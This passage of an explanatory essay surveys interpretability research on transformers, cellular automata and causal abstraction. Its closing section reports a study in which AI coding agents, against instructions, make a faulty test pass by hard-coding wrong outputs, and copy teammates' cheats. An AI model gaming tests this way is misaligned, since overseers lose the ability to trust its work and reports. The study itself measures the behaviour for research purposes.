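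The experiments show that the beliefs are present in the activations, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them to update its predictions. The beliefs also don't have to take this form, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without a linear map of this kind. The researchers also knew the hidden process in advance, so they knew which figure to look for.

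*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies networks trained on processes whose most compact descriptions use the mathematics of quantum states. The networks match those descriptions more closely than they match a conventional approximation, even though they run on ordinary computers. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to study how the mechanism depends on scale.

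### From beliefs to attention heads

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues used the theory of beliefs to predict what individual parts of a network should do. An ideal observer updates a belief one token at a time, with each update building on the last, but an attention layer has to combine all the earlier tokens at once. The researchers therefore worked out what a network could achieve if each token separately corrected the starting belief.

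The size of each correction follows from how quickly the hidden state changes. In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays in the same state. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between any two states' probabilities by (1 − 2*x*) − *x* = 1 − 3*x*, so a token seen *n* steps ago should count in proportion to (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ. At *x* = 0.15, the factors for one, two and three steps are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The attention weights in the trained network fell at this rate and depended very little on which tokens were present.

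The formula also predicts when one attention head won't be enough. If *x* is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3*x* is negative, so a token should count alternately for and against a state as it gets older, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head did worse on these processes, while those with two reached the predicted solution. The two heads push in opposite directions, and the difference between them gives the alternating pattern.

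Examining the two heads separately could have shown where each one attends and what it adds. The theory explains why there have to be two. Particle speeds explained a density rule's errors in a similar way, but the theory's prediction came from the data-generating process rather than from recordings of the trained system.

After attention, the activations form a fractal, but not the one that represents the ideal beliefs. A block of neurons then bends the first fractal into the second, a step the researchers could describe but not fully explain. Their predictions for the first stage, before the bending, were also less accurate when the tokens gave very strong evidence about the hidden state.

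### Large patterns with parts of their own

A belief about many things at once could need a very large number of dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks avoid this by representing beliefs about separate things separately. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes.

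Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief covering every combination varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

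The researchers then made the separate version inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and made better predictions.

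A large-scale description can divide into parts that researchers can study one at a time. Here the parts are planes in activation space, and one plane can involve many neurons. Shai and colleagues hope that large models contain similar planes, because researchers would then not have to understand an entire network at once. But their data came from processes designed to be separate, and natural language may not divide as neatly.

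*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the first search for such figures in a language model. The method splits the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into features, groups related features, and tests whether each group forms a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. It found 13 promising groups. A few features can cover a triangle by accident, so the position inside the triangle also has to predict something that no single feature does. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text to check it against.

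### Building up from features

Other researchers start from the parts because they have no theory that predicts the large pattern. Besides attention layers, a language model contains blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each position in a text. Polysemantic neurons make these blocks hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained substitutes called cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the blocks' outputs using features that are easier to interpret.

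With the substitutes in place, the researchers can trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph, in which each link is a claim about how one feature contributes to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature might stand for Jordan and another for sport, and the two together might activate a feature for a discussion of basketball.

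The team developed the method on an 18-layer model. Anthropic then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it offered to the public. One result, noted by Willison (2025), was that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Finding this did not require a theory of the whole model, so it is a success for work that begins with components.

However, Anthropic says that its method shows only part of what happens when Claude responds. Its researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoders replace the blocks of neurons but not the attention layers. The attention patterns are fixed to those of the original model, so a graph can show what information moved between two words but not why the model attended to one word from the other. Any mismatch between the transcoders and the original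 blocks appears in the graph as an unexplained error.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, just as a list of the collisions in one run of an automaton explains only that run. A catalogue that holds for every run would be more useful. Researchers can look for features and links that recur across many graphs, but a few successful examples don't show how the model behaves in general.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are designed to have components that are easier to study. During training, the researchers force most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then remove everything a model doesn't need for a simple task and study the circuit that remains. These circuits are about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

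In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. Researchers who know what these parts do and how they connect know the algorithm and need no further large-scale description.

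For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The results show what networks can learn under this constraint, and ordinary networks may learn something different.

### When the parts were enough

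Explaining the parts separately was enough when each variable in the algorithm belonged to one part, as in the quotation-mark circuit. One neuron there indicates whether a quotation mark is present and another indicates its type, so explaining each neuron also explains a step of the algorithm. In modular addition, the crucial quantity is the angle of *a* + *b*, which researchers can read only by combining many neurons. In the process with 36 beliefs, they had to combine all the layers.

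Attribution graphs also depend on a change of description. Researchers had to replace the neurons with features from a trained substitute before they could trace anything, so the graphs are not simply an example of building up from parts. This change is smaller than moving from neurons to angles or beliefs. With weight-sparse models, researchers avoid it by forcing the network to fit the parts they want to study.

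Researchers can't know in advance which parts of a network will correspond to steps in the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and whole populations as a hypothesis. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the computation survives elsewhere in the population. If a pattern across many neurons seems to explain it, they should check whether a few neurons are enough. The clock and pizza networks show why this matters, because their neurons look alike individually, and the argument about whether their algorithms differ depended on how researchers grouped the neurons.

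In the successful large-scale accounts, the researchers already knew the task. Modular addition can be written in one line, the researchers who used Mess3 had written the hidden process themselves, and the Santa Fe group knew that its automata were classifying densities. There is no comparable formula for what a language model does when it answers a question, which is a practical reason to start with its features even if they turn out to be the wrong parts.

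## Finding and testing a high-level description

Without a known task to guide them, researchers need another way to find useful terms for describing a system's large-scale behavior. They also need to test whether those terms reflect the system itself, since an observer can divide almost any recording into patterns. Cellular automata researchers have worked on both problems for decades.

### Particles as the middle level

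Crutchfield and colleagues relate their account of the density rule to Marr's three levels, which separate the problem a system solves, the process it uses and the machinery that carries it out. Success rates and settling times belong to the first level, because they describe how well a rule does the task. A recording of every 0 and 1 belongs to the third. Neither explains how the automaton reaches an answer. The particles belong to the second level, because they represent facts about the starting configuration, and their movements and collisions make up the algorithm.

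Within this account, the group treats each collision as one decision. Several collisions together form what it calls a geometric subroutine, such as the contest between neighbouring white and black blocks. The whole computation consists of many such contests in different places and at different scales.

The group also argues that Marr overlooked three points about representations:

- They can arise from a system's own dynamics, as the checkerboard does, without anyone choosing them.
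- Detecting them requires a formal definition, or the result will depend on who is looking.
- What they do follows from how they move and interact. Gamma affects the answer because it collides with beta when a white block runs out, whatever an observer takes gamma to mean.

The density work only partly meets the second requirement. The group picked out the three domains by eye and then relied on a formal definition of a domain. Checking a candidate domain against the definition takes no personal judgement, but someone still has to propose it.

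### Searching for domains

A computer can also propose candidates. If a small machine describes a set of configurations, the computer can combine it with the rule to get a new machine that describes the same set one step later. The set is a domain if the original machine comes back after a few steps and can get from each of its states to every other. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* reports that no general formula for domains exists, but a computer can list candidate machines in order of size and test each one exactly. This search can prove that a rule has a domain but not that it has none, because there is always a larger machine to try.

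Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata*, looked for a connection between domains and the rule table. Inside its domain, rule 18 acts like rule 90, a group automaton, so it is additive there. They found that every known domain of an elementary rule is additive in this way, sometimes only over several steps at once. But they know of a radius-2 rule with a domain that isn't additive, so additivity can't define a domain. They conjecture that, conversely, if a non-additive rule acts additively on a suitable set of configurations, that set is a domain.

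Researchers can also start from recordings. An ε-machine, as in the belief experiments, groups all pasts that predict the same future. Applying this directly to a ring of 149 cells would mean treating every possible configuration as a separate symbol, and no recording could be long enough for that. In practice, researchers apply the method to one cell at a time, using only the part of the past that could have affected that cell.

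### Local causal states

Suppose that influence travels at most *c* cells per step. The past lightcone of cell *r* at time *t* contains the cell itself and every earlier cell that could have affected it, which means every cell *r*′ at time *t*′ with |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ *c*(*t* − *t*′). The future lightcone, *L*⁺, contains every later cell that it could affect. Two past lightcones with contents ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability:

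Pr(*L*⁺ | ℓ₁) = Pr(*L*⁺ | ℓ₂)

A local causal state is the set of all past lightcones that are equivalent to one another. To label a recording, a program looks up each cell's past lightcone and labels the cell with the state that contains it.

Rule 18's domain shows how the labels differ from the raw 0s and 1s. The left side below shows part of the domain, and the right side shows the states, A and B:

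```
step 0   1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1     B A B A B A B A B A B A B
step 1     1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1         B A B A B A B A B A B
step 2       1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0             B A B A B A B A B
```

A marks the cells that have to be 0, and B marks the cells that are free to be 0 or 1. Each cell switches label at every step, and the cells on either side of it have the opposite label. A 0 in state A therefore looks the same as a 0 in state B but has a different future. A cell in state B has the same range of futures, with the same probabilities, whether it is 0 or 1, as long as the free cells are random. Labeling the cells this way turns the irregular picture on the left into a perfect checkerboard.

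The program can tell the two kinds of 0 apart only if the past lightcone contains a 1, because in the domain a 1 can only be on a B cell. This is probably one reason rule 18 needed lightcones reaching eight steps back, when three steps were enough for rules 54 and 110. Longer lightcones quickly make the analysis harder because they allow many more possible pasts. At radius 1, the contents of a lightcone three steps deep depend only on its seven oldest cells, so at most 128 pasts can occur. At eight steps the number is 131,072. At radius 3, the radius of the evolved density rules, eight steps would allow more than 500 trillion.

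In every known case, labelling a recording of a domain has given the same repeating pattern as the definition based on the rule. For instance, Rule 54's background alternates between repeats of 0001 and repeats of 1110, and both methods divide it into the same eight states. Rupe and Crutchfield conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent. However, the researchers started each run inside a domain they already knew, so these comparisons were not blind searches.

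The labels can also reveal structure inside particles. When two of rule 54's particles collide and form a third, parts of the original two appear in its labels. The methods agree less well on rule 18's particles. The earlier definition lets a particle widen in a single step by much more than the distance any influence could travel in that step. Local causal states exclude such jumps, but they leave some cells that belong to neither the domain nor a particle, which the researchers had to handle separately.

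The labelling method needs only a recording, so researchers can apply it where there is no rule table. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that the method picks out structures in fluid flows that agree well with those found by specialised geometric methods. Because these methods rest on different assumptions, their agreement makes it less likely that the structures are an artefact of any one of them.

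### Measuring complexity and information transfer

*Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) scores each cell by its local complexity, which is −log₂ of the probability of the cell's local causal state. A background state found at half of all cells scores 1 bit, and a state found at one cell in 1,024 scores 10 bits. In pictures of these scores, particles show up as dark tracks on a pale background. The same program worked on rules 110 and 54 without adjustment and revealed small phase shifts in rule 54 that are hard to see in the raw picture.

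Shalizi and colleagues argue that the average amount of information needed for prediction is a property of the system, not of any particular model. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive information, and any other grouping that is equally coarse and predicts equally well differs only in its labels. This is a good argument, but it depends on prediction being the goal. A single number also can't distinguish two kinds of particle that are equally rare. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* makes a similar criticism, that the filter helps people see structures but doesn't describe them.

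The same team's second filter measures sensitivity, which is how much changing a small patch of cells alters the result of running the rule. Both filters find the irregular boundaries that wander between domains in rule 146. These boundaries score high on complexity, because predicting them takes more information, but low on sensitivity, because their movements depend on what happens in the domains on either side. For rule 110, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.014. So researchers who agree on which structures exist may still disagree on which ones matter, depending on whether they want to predict the system or change it.

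Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, tested the idea that particles carry information. Their measure, local transfer entropy, is the amount that one neighbour's state adds to a prediction of a cell's next state:

*t* = log₂ [*p*(next state | own past, neighbour) / *p*(next state | own past)]

One version of the measure also includes the cell's other neighbours in both probabilities. At one point in a moving particle of rule 110, the probability of the cell's actual next state was 0.038 when the left neighbour was ignored and 1 when it was included, so the transfer was log₂(1/0.038), or about 4.7 bits. At a similar point in the background, the probabilities were 0.96 and 1, so the transfer was only about 0.06 bits.

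The result depends on how many of a cell's earlier states the observer uses. The particles did not stand out with one earlier state but did with six, which are enough to predict the next state in an undisturbed background that repeats every seven steps, as Rule 110's does. With sixteen, mostly the front edges of moving particles remained visible, and a stationary particle disappeared because its cells had become predictable from their own past. The measure could miss the density rule's stationary beta for the same reason, even though the contests between blocks depend on collisions with it.

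Lizier and colleagues conclude that particles are the dominant carriers of information in these automata, though not the only ones. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation in complex systems* (2008) reports the same for an evolved density rule, in which some particles carry information several cells per step. Part of this result follows from the measure, since anything that moves through a predictable background is hard to predict from a cell's own past. The measure also doesn't show what the information is about. For example, it highlights Rule 110's particles in runs from random starts, where the automaton has no task.

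### When a method finds nothing

Pita reported no known domain in rule 30. The rule may have none, or its simplest domain may need a larger machine than anyone has tried. Its behaviour might also have a readable description that doesn't involve domains.

Rule 22 shows that a search can miss structure that exists. Shalizi and colleagues found no distinct structures in it with either filter, and Lizier and colleagues found plenty of information transfer but no coherent pattern. But Crutchfield and McTague identified a domain in rule 22 in unpublished work. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* shows that the domain's labels repeat every four cells and every four steps, although the raw picture looks disordered. That analysis used lightcones ten steps deep, while Shalizi and colleagues used three. Its run started inside the domain, so it doesn't show how common the domain is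 in ordinary runs.

A method can also make simple behaviour look complicated. Under rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of itself and its left neighbour is 1, and its right neighbour has no effect. When Rupe and Crutchfield used ordinary lightcones, they found several local causal states with no obvious repeating pattern. The right-hand part of the past lightcone contains information that determines one of the cells in the future lightcone, so different pasts predict different futures. When they cut the lightcones in half to match the direction in which influence travels, only one state remained. They could choose the correct half because they knew the rule, and they expected a single state because rule 60 is additive.

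### Matching an algorithm to a network

These methods are hard to apply to trained networks. Lightcones are useful only where influence spreads locally, which it doesn't in a transformer, and long passages of text rarely repeat exactly. Researchers therefore often start with a proposed algorithm and test whether the network's internal states match it.

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. A map links each variable in the proposed algorithm to some part of the network's internal state. Researchers then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining similarly requires the simplified system to keep matching the detailed one as they run, but causal abstraction requires them to match after interventions too.

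Consider a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might add *a* and *b* first, or it might add *b* and *c* first. Both methods always give the same answer, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses. Suppose researchers suspect that one neuron holds the result of the first addition. They run the network on 4, 5 and 9 and save the neuron's activation. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation with the saved one. The possible outputs mean different things:

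| Output | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 12 | The neuron holds *a* + *b*: the saved 4 + 5, plus the new 3 |
| 15 | The neuron holds *b* + *c*: the new 1, plus the saved 5 + 9 |
| 6 | The neuron's activation makes no difference to the answer |

A single swap could give the expected output by chance, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons, so the map has to combine them. Most researchers use linear maps, which are weighted sums of activations, because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly.

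### Too many explanations

More than one algorithm can pass these tests for the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) borrows the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. For example, if an output is always (*p* + *q*) times the input, measurements can show that *p* + *q* is 5, but not whether *p* is 2 or 4.

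Explaining a network requires identifying an algorithm and where in the network it happens. Méloux and colleagues tested candidate explanations against the field's existing criteria in a setting where they could list every candidate. Incompatible explanations passed at every stage. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes therefore has no reason to think it is the only one.

The formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm, so a match gives no information about how the network works.

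The density automaton shows how a powerful map can spoil the test. Suppose a "high-level algorithm" has just one variable, the majority colour at the start, and one instruction, which is to turn every cell that colour. The map finds the variable by counting the 1s in the starting configuration. An intervention swaps in a starting configuration with the opposite majority, and the final colour usually changes too. The algorithm matches the 32-digit rule on about 77.5 per cent of random starts on 149 cells, because that is how often the rule gives the right answer. It would always match a perfect classifier. But it doesn't explain how the automaton works, because the counting is done in the map.

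Allowing only linear maps rules out tricks like this, but it might also rule out correct explanations, since a network could encode a variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because no principle determines how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match. They conclude that causal abstraction needs to be combined with assumptions about how networks encode information.

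The Santa Fe group's map from cells to particles was constrained in two ways. The domain filter has only a few internal states, so it can't count the 1s on a large ring. The map's categories also had to satisfy the definition of a domain, which doesn't involve majorities or scores. The group could have chosen other domains, but it couldn't make up a category just to improve the match.

### Living with several explanations

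Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or lets people change it reliably, even if it isn't unique. This may be enough if the goal is only to steer a model in familiar situations. It is riskier in unfamiliar ones, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones. They also point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would eliminate some competing explanations.

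Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They give the example of feature splitting, where a sparse autoencoder divides a model's activity into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. They don't see this as a failure, as people who expect a single correct list of features do, and they see causal abstraction as a way to relate coarser and finer descriptions.

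This is a good answer when the explanations are compatible. A coarse list of features and a finer one can both be right, just as the particle catalogue and the rule table both correctly describe the same automaton. It doesn't help when the explanations are incompatible. If the network in the addition example computes its answer only by adding *a* and *b* first, it can't also compute it only by adding *b* and *c* first.

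Hu and colleagues try to set out what each kind of evidence can establish, starting from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In activation patching, where researchers replace an activation with one from another run, the result can change with how they corrupt the input and how they score the output. Similarly, the results of the transfer-entropy experiments can depend on whether the histories contain one, six or sixteen states.

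They also distinguish information that is present in a network from information the network uses. Researchers can often read a variable from a network's activations even though it does not affect the network's answer. Similarly, the checkerboard in the generation 8 density rule was a real domain, but removing it did not change the score. Meeting the formal definition of a domain shows that a pattern belongs to the automaton, but not that it helps with the task.

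Even if removing a part changes the output, the part's role may be unclear. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing, while permanently destroying it only temporarily disrupted their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream regions, so its immediate effect did not reliably show what the silenced region did. They recommend identifying a part's role by predicting which other quantities an intervention should change, in what direction, and which it should leave the same.

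The next step is to find out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to move, an area in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The comparison showed that each side could restore the other's activity, which experiments on one side alone could not have established.

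Finally, Hu and colleagues suggest checking what stays the same when training or model size changes. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm has stayed fairly constant while the components that carry it out changed. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that lie in the same larger subspaces. Such stability is some evidence that a description doesn't just reflect one training run or one measurement. But a stable description may still be incomplete, since two density rules with the same particle catalogue can have different scores.

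### Predicting mistakes

The particle models had to reproduce a rule's score on their own, starting from condensation, so a missing piece could affect the result, as it did for the generation 18 rule. A causal abstraction test, by contrast, can succeed for one variable while leaving most of a network unexplained.

The particle account also explained mistakes, such as those caused by the unequal particle speeds in example b. Mistakes are stronger evidence for a particular algorithm than correct answers are, because every correct algorithm gives the same answers, while different flawed algorithms tend to fail on different inputs.

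Interventions like those in causal abstraction would give a stricter test than matching total scores. In the earlier contest between a white block of 10 cells and a black block of 14, the border should end up 8 cells to the right of where it began. If someone shortens the black block to 8 cells and leaves everything else alone, the formula 2(*B* − *W*) predicts that the border will end up 4 cells to the left, apart from small effects of particle width. This prediction concerns a step inside the run and doesn't depend on any measured frequencies.

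Mistakes can be just as useful in studying neural networks. For example, if a network that does modular addition is restricted to one circle, errors concentrated on pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other on that circle would suggest the pizza method rather than the clock method.

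## Learned systems made of many similar parts

Some trained systems are closer to the density automaton than any transformer is, because they consist of many copies of one part, each reacting to its neighbours. Neural cellular automata also have a grid and a shared rule, but they learn the rule through training. Groups of AI agents have no fixed grid and far more complicated units, but the units are still similar and respond to one another.

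### One small network in every cell

In a neural cellular automaton, every cell runs a copy of the same small trained network instead of looking up its next state in a table. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called channels. Some channels are visible as colour and the rest are hidden. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, write the update as

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *f*(*X*ᵢ(*t*))

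where *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers in cell *i*, *X*ᵢ contains the lists of all the cells in the 3 × 3 block around it, and *f* is the network. For each channel, the network receives the cell's own value and how steeply the value changes horizontally and vertically. It outputs an amount to add to each channel. At every step a random selection of cells skips the update, so the cells can't depend on a shared clock.

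During training, the automaton runs for many steps, then a program compares the result with a target and adjusts the weights identically for every cell. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review of the field, credits the idea to Mordvintsev and colleagues, who grew images from a single cell in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. Some of their models were trained only to keep a finished image stable but often also repaired damage. Distill's *Thread*, a collection of articles on such systems, describes automata that recognise handwritten digits. According to *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026), most early applications were toy problems because training had to store every intermediate state, but a less demanding training method has since allowed more practical ones.

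Researchers know much less about how the cells do these things. *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* argues that the automata learn distributed, local algorithms, but the argument starts from their behaviour. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, studied the five hidden channels of an automaton that classifies digits. In pictures of these channels, one seems to mark edges and another the points where lines cross, whether the digit is full-size or half-size. The average similarity between channels was close to zero, which Guichard and Nichele take as a sign that each has a specialised role. This is weak evidence, because positive and negative values can cancel in an average, and two channels can differ without either having an identifiable role.

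Their transfer experiment is more convincing. They trained one automaton on the digits 0 to 5 and gave its hidden channels to a second automaton, which then learned all ten digits from a few examples of each. The hidden channels must therefore carry general information about shapes. It is still unknown how the cells produce this information.

Hartl and colleagues found a way to control the large-scale result without explaining how the cells work. They made rank-one changes to the weights, in which every row of the added numbers is a multiple of the same row. One such change stretches the finished image horizontally, and another stretches it vertically. Changes learned on one image also worked on very different images if the automata shared the same basic network.

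### Trained rules written out as tables

A neural automaton whose cells have only two states can be turned into an ordinary rule table. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) trained two-dimensional automata to remember whether the grid started mostly black or mostly white, even as random noise kept flipping cells. After training, they recorded the network's output for all 512 possible 3 × 3 blocks, which gave them the complete rule as 512 bits.

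A good memory has to erase islands of the wrong colour quickly, much as the hand-written rule of 1978 does in one dimension. Pajouheshgar and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, a majority vote among cells in the 3 × 3 block gives a reliable memory if and only if a half-turn changes the shape of the voting region.

A straight border with black on the left and white on the right shows why. Suppose it moves right under a symmetric vote. Turning the grid by 180 degrees gives a border with white on the left that moves left. Swapping the colours, which makes no difference to a majority vote, puts black back on the left, but the border still moves left. The same border can't move both ways, so it stays where it is. This argument also explains, without a simulation, why the local majority rule got stuck on the density task.

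None of the learned rules works by majority vote. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced reliable memories. Pajouheshgar and colleagues describe these memories by what happens to islands in recorded runs. Islands shrink into small triangles under one rule and are squeezed along a slanting line under another.

The team also tried mean-field theory, a standard shortcut from physics that replaces each cell's neighbours with the average over the whole grid. For one asymmetric majority vote, it predicts that the memory survives until noise replaces 47 per cent of updates, but in simulations the limit is about 26 per cent. For the three learned rules they studied most closely, it predicts no memory at all, because averaging discards the shapes of the islands, which those rules depend on. One of the three works only with some noise, so someone who tested it without noise would wrongly conclude that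 it wasn't a reliable memory.

Single table entries matter less here than in the density rules, where generations 17 and 18 differed by three bits. For the majority vote and two of the learned rules, the team had to flip at least 50 of the 512 bits at random before half of the altered rules failed to erase islands. The test was lenient because it left out the noise.

### A learned rule made of logic gates

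A table specifies the rule, but not in a compact form. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google trained automata whose shared rule is a circuit of logic gates (*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, 2025). A logic gate takes two bits and outputs one. There are 16 possible gates, including AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. After training, a diagram of the gates and their wiring specifies the whole rule.

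Training usually makes small adjustments, which is impossible when a gate must be one kind or another. Miotti and colleagues therefore used a method in which each gate starts as a mixture of all 16 kinds. Training adjusts only the mixture, and the wiring stays fixed. Each kind of gate also has a version that accepts values between 0 and 1. For inputs *a* and *b*, AND becomes *ab* and OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*.

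Suppose a gate is 70 per cent AND and 30 per cent OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the gate outputs 0.3. If a lower output would bring the final pattern closer to the target, training increases the share of AND. When training ends, each gate keeps only the kind with the largest share, so this one becomes an ordinary AND gate.

The rule has two stages. Several small circuits first compare a cell with its eight neighbours, and a larger circuit combines their outputs with the cell's own bits to produce its next state. The team trained it on four tasks:

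| Task | Bits per cell | Steps | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 1 | 336 |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Outline of a lizard | 128 | 12 | 577 |
| Diagonal stripes in several colours | 64 | 30 | 465 |

Active gates are those that do more than pass one input through unchanged.

For the Game of Life, the training data contained all 512 possible neighbourhoods, and the circuit got every one right. We therefore know that it carries out Conway's rule, even without understanding its 336 gates. It also produced gliders on larger grids, although it was trained only on single steps. However, the gates are a poor guide to the rule, because a circuit that adds up the eight neighbours needs only a few dozen gates.

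The checkerboard is more interesting because nobody supplied a local rule for it. Training scored only one of each cell's eight bits, and only at the last step, so it did not specify the other seven bits or the steps leading to the pattern. Miotti and colleagues removed the gates with no connection to the output and show the remaining five in a diagram.

They then ran the circuit to learn how it behaves. The checkerboard spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. The circuit also works on a grid four times larger if it runs for four times as many steps. It maintains the pattern around dead cells, repairs the damaged area if those cells come back, and still works when only 60 per cent of the cells update at each step. Miotti and colleagues call the direction "intriguing" and say that the success on larger grids raises a question about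 what this kind of model tends to learn. They don't derive any of these results from the five gates.

A made-up rule shows that such a derivation can be easy. Take a single row in which each cell has a visible bit and a hidden bit. At every step, a cell's visible bit becomes the opposite of its left neighbour's hidden bit, and its hidden bit becomes a copy of its left neighbour's visible bit. Beyond the left edge, everything counts as 0. The whole rule needs one NOT gate and one wire. The visible bits then settle like this, where a question mark can be anything:

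```
step 0   ? ? ? ? ? ?
step 1   1 ? ? ? ? ?
step 2   1 1 ? ? ? ?
step 3   1 1 0 ? ? ?
step 4   1 1 0 0 ? ?
step 5   1 1 0 0 1 ?
```

The stripes spread to the right because each cell depends only on its left neighbour. For the same reason, a row four times as long needs four times as many steps, and correct values from the left soon overwrite any damage. If some cells skip an update, the stripes arrive later but are still correct. The same explanation may cover most of what Miotti and colleagues observed if the five gates in the Google circuit read mainly from cells below and to the left, which anyone could check from their diagram.

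This approach probably won't work for the lizard, because its circuit has 577 active gates, each cell has 128 bits, and Miotti and colleagues report little about how the circuit works beyond the number of gates. They suggest that circuits grow to match the complexity of the pattern. Three patterns are not much evidence for this, especially since the automata also differed in size and pruning reduced the checkerboard's gate count from 22 to 5.

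*A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) describes the method as a way to recover interpretable rules, which is fair if "interpretable" refers to the rule for one cell. It also says that even basic arithmetic is hard to express with logic gates. Miotti and colleagues say that training is numerically unstable, so larger tasks remain difficult.

### How cheating spreads among agents

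An AI agent is a language model that can act, for instance by writing files and running code. Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads through such teams. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests, one of which passed only if the code returned a wrong answer. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

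When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid changed one detail of the record at a time to find out why. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Approval therefore affects how often agents cheat, but agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

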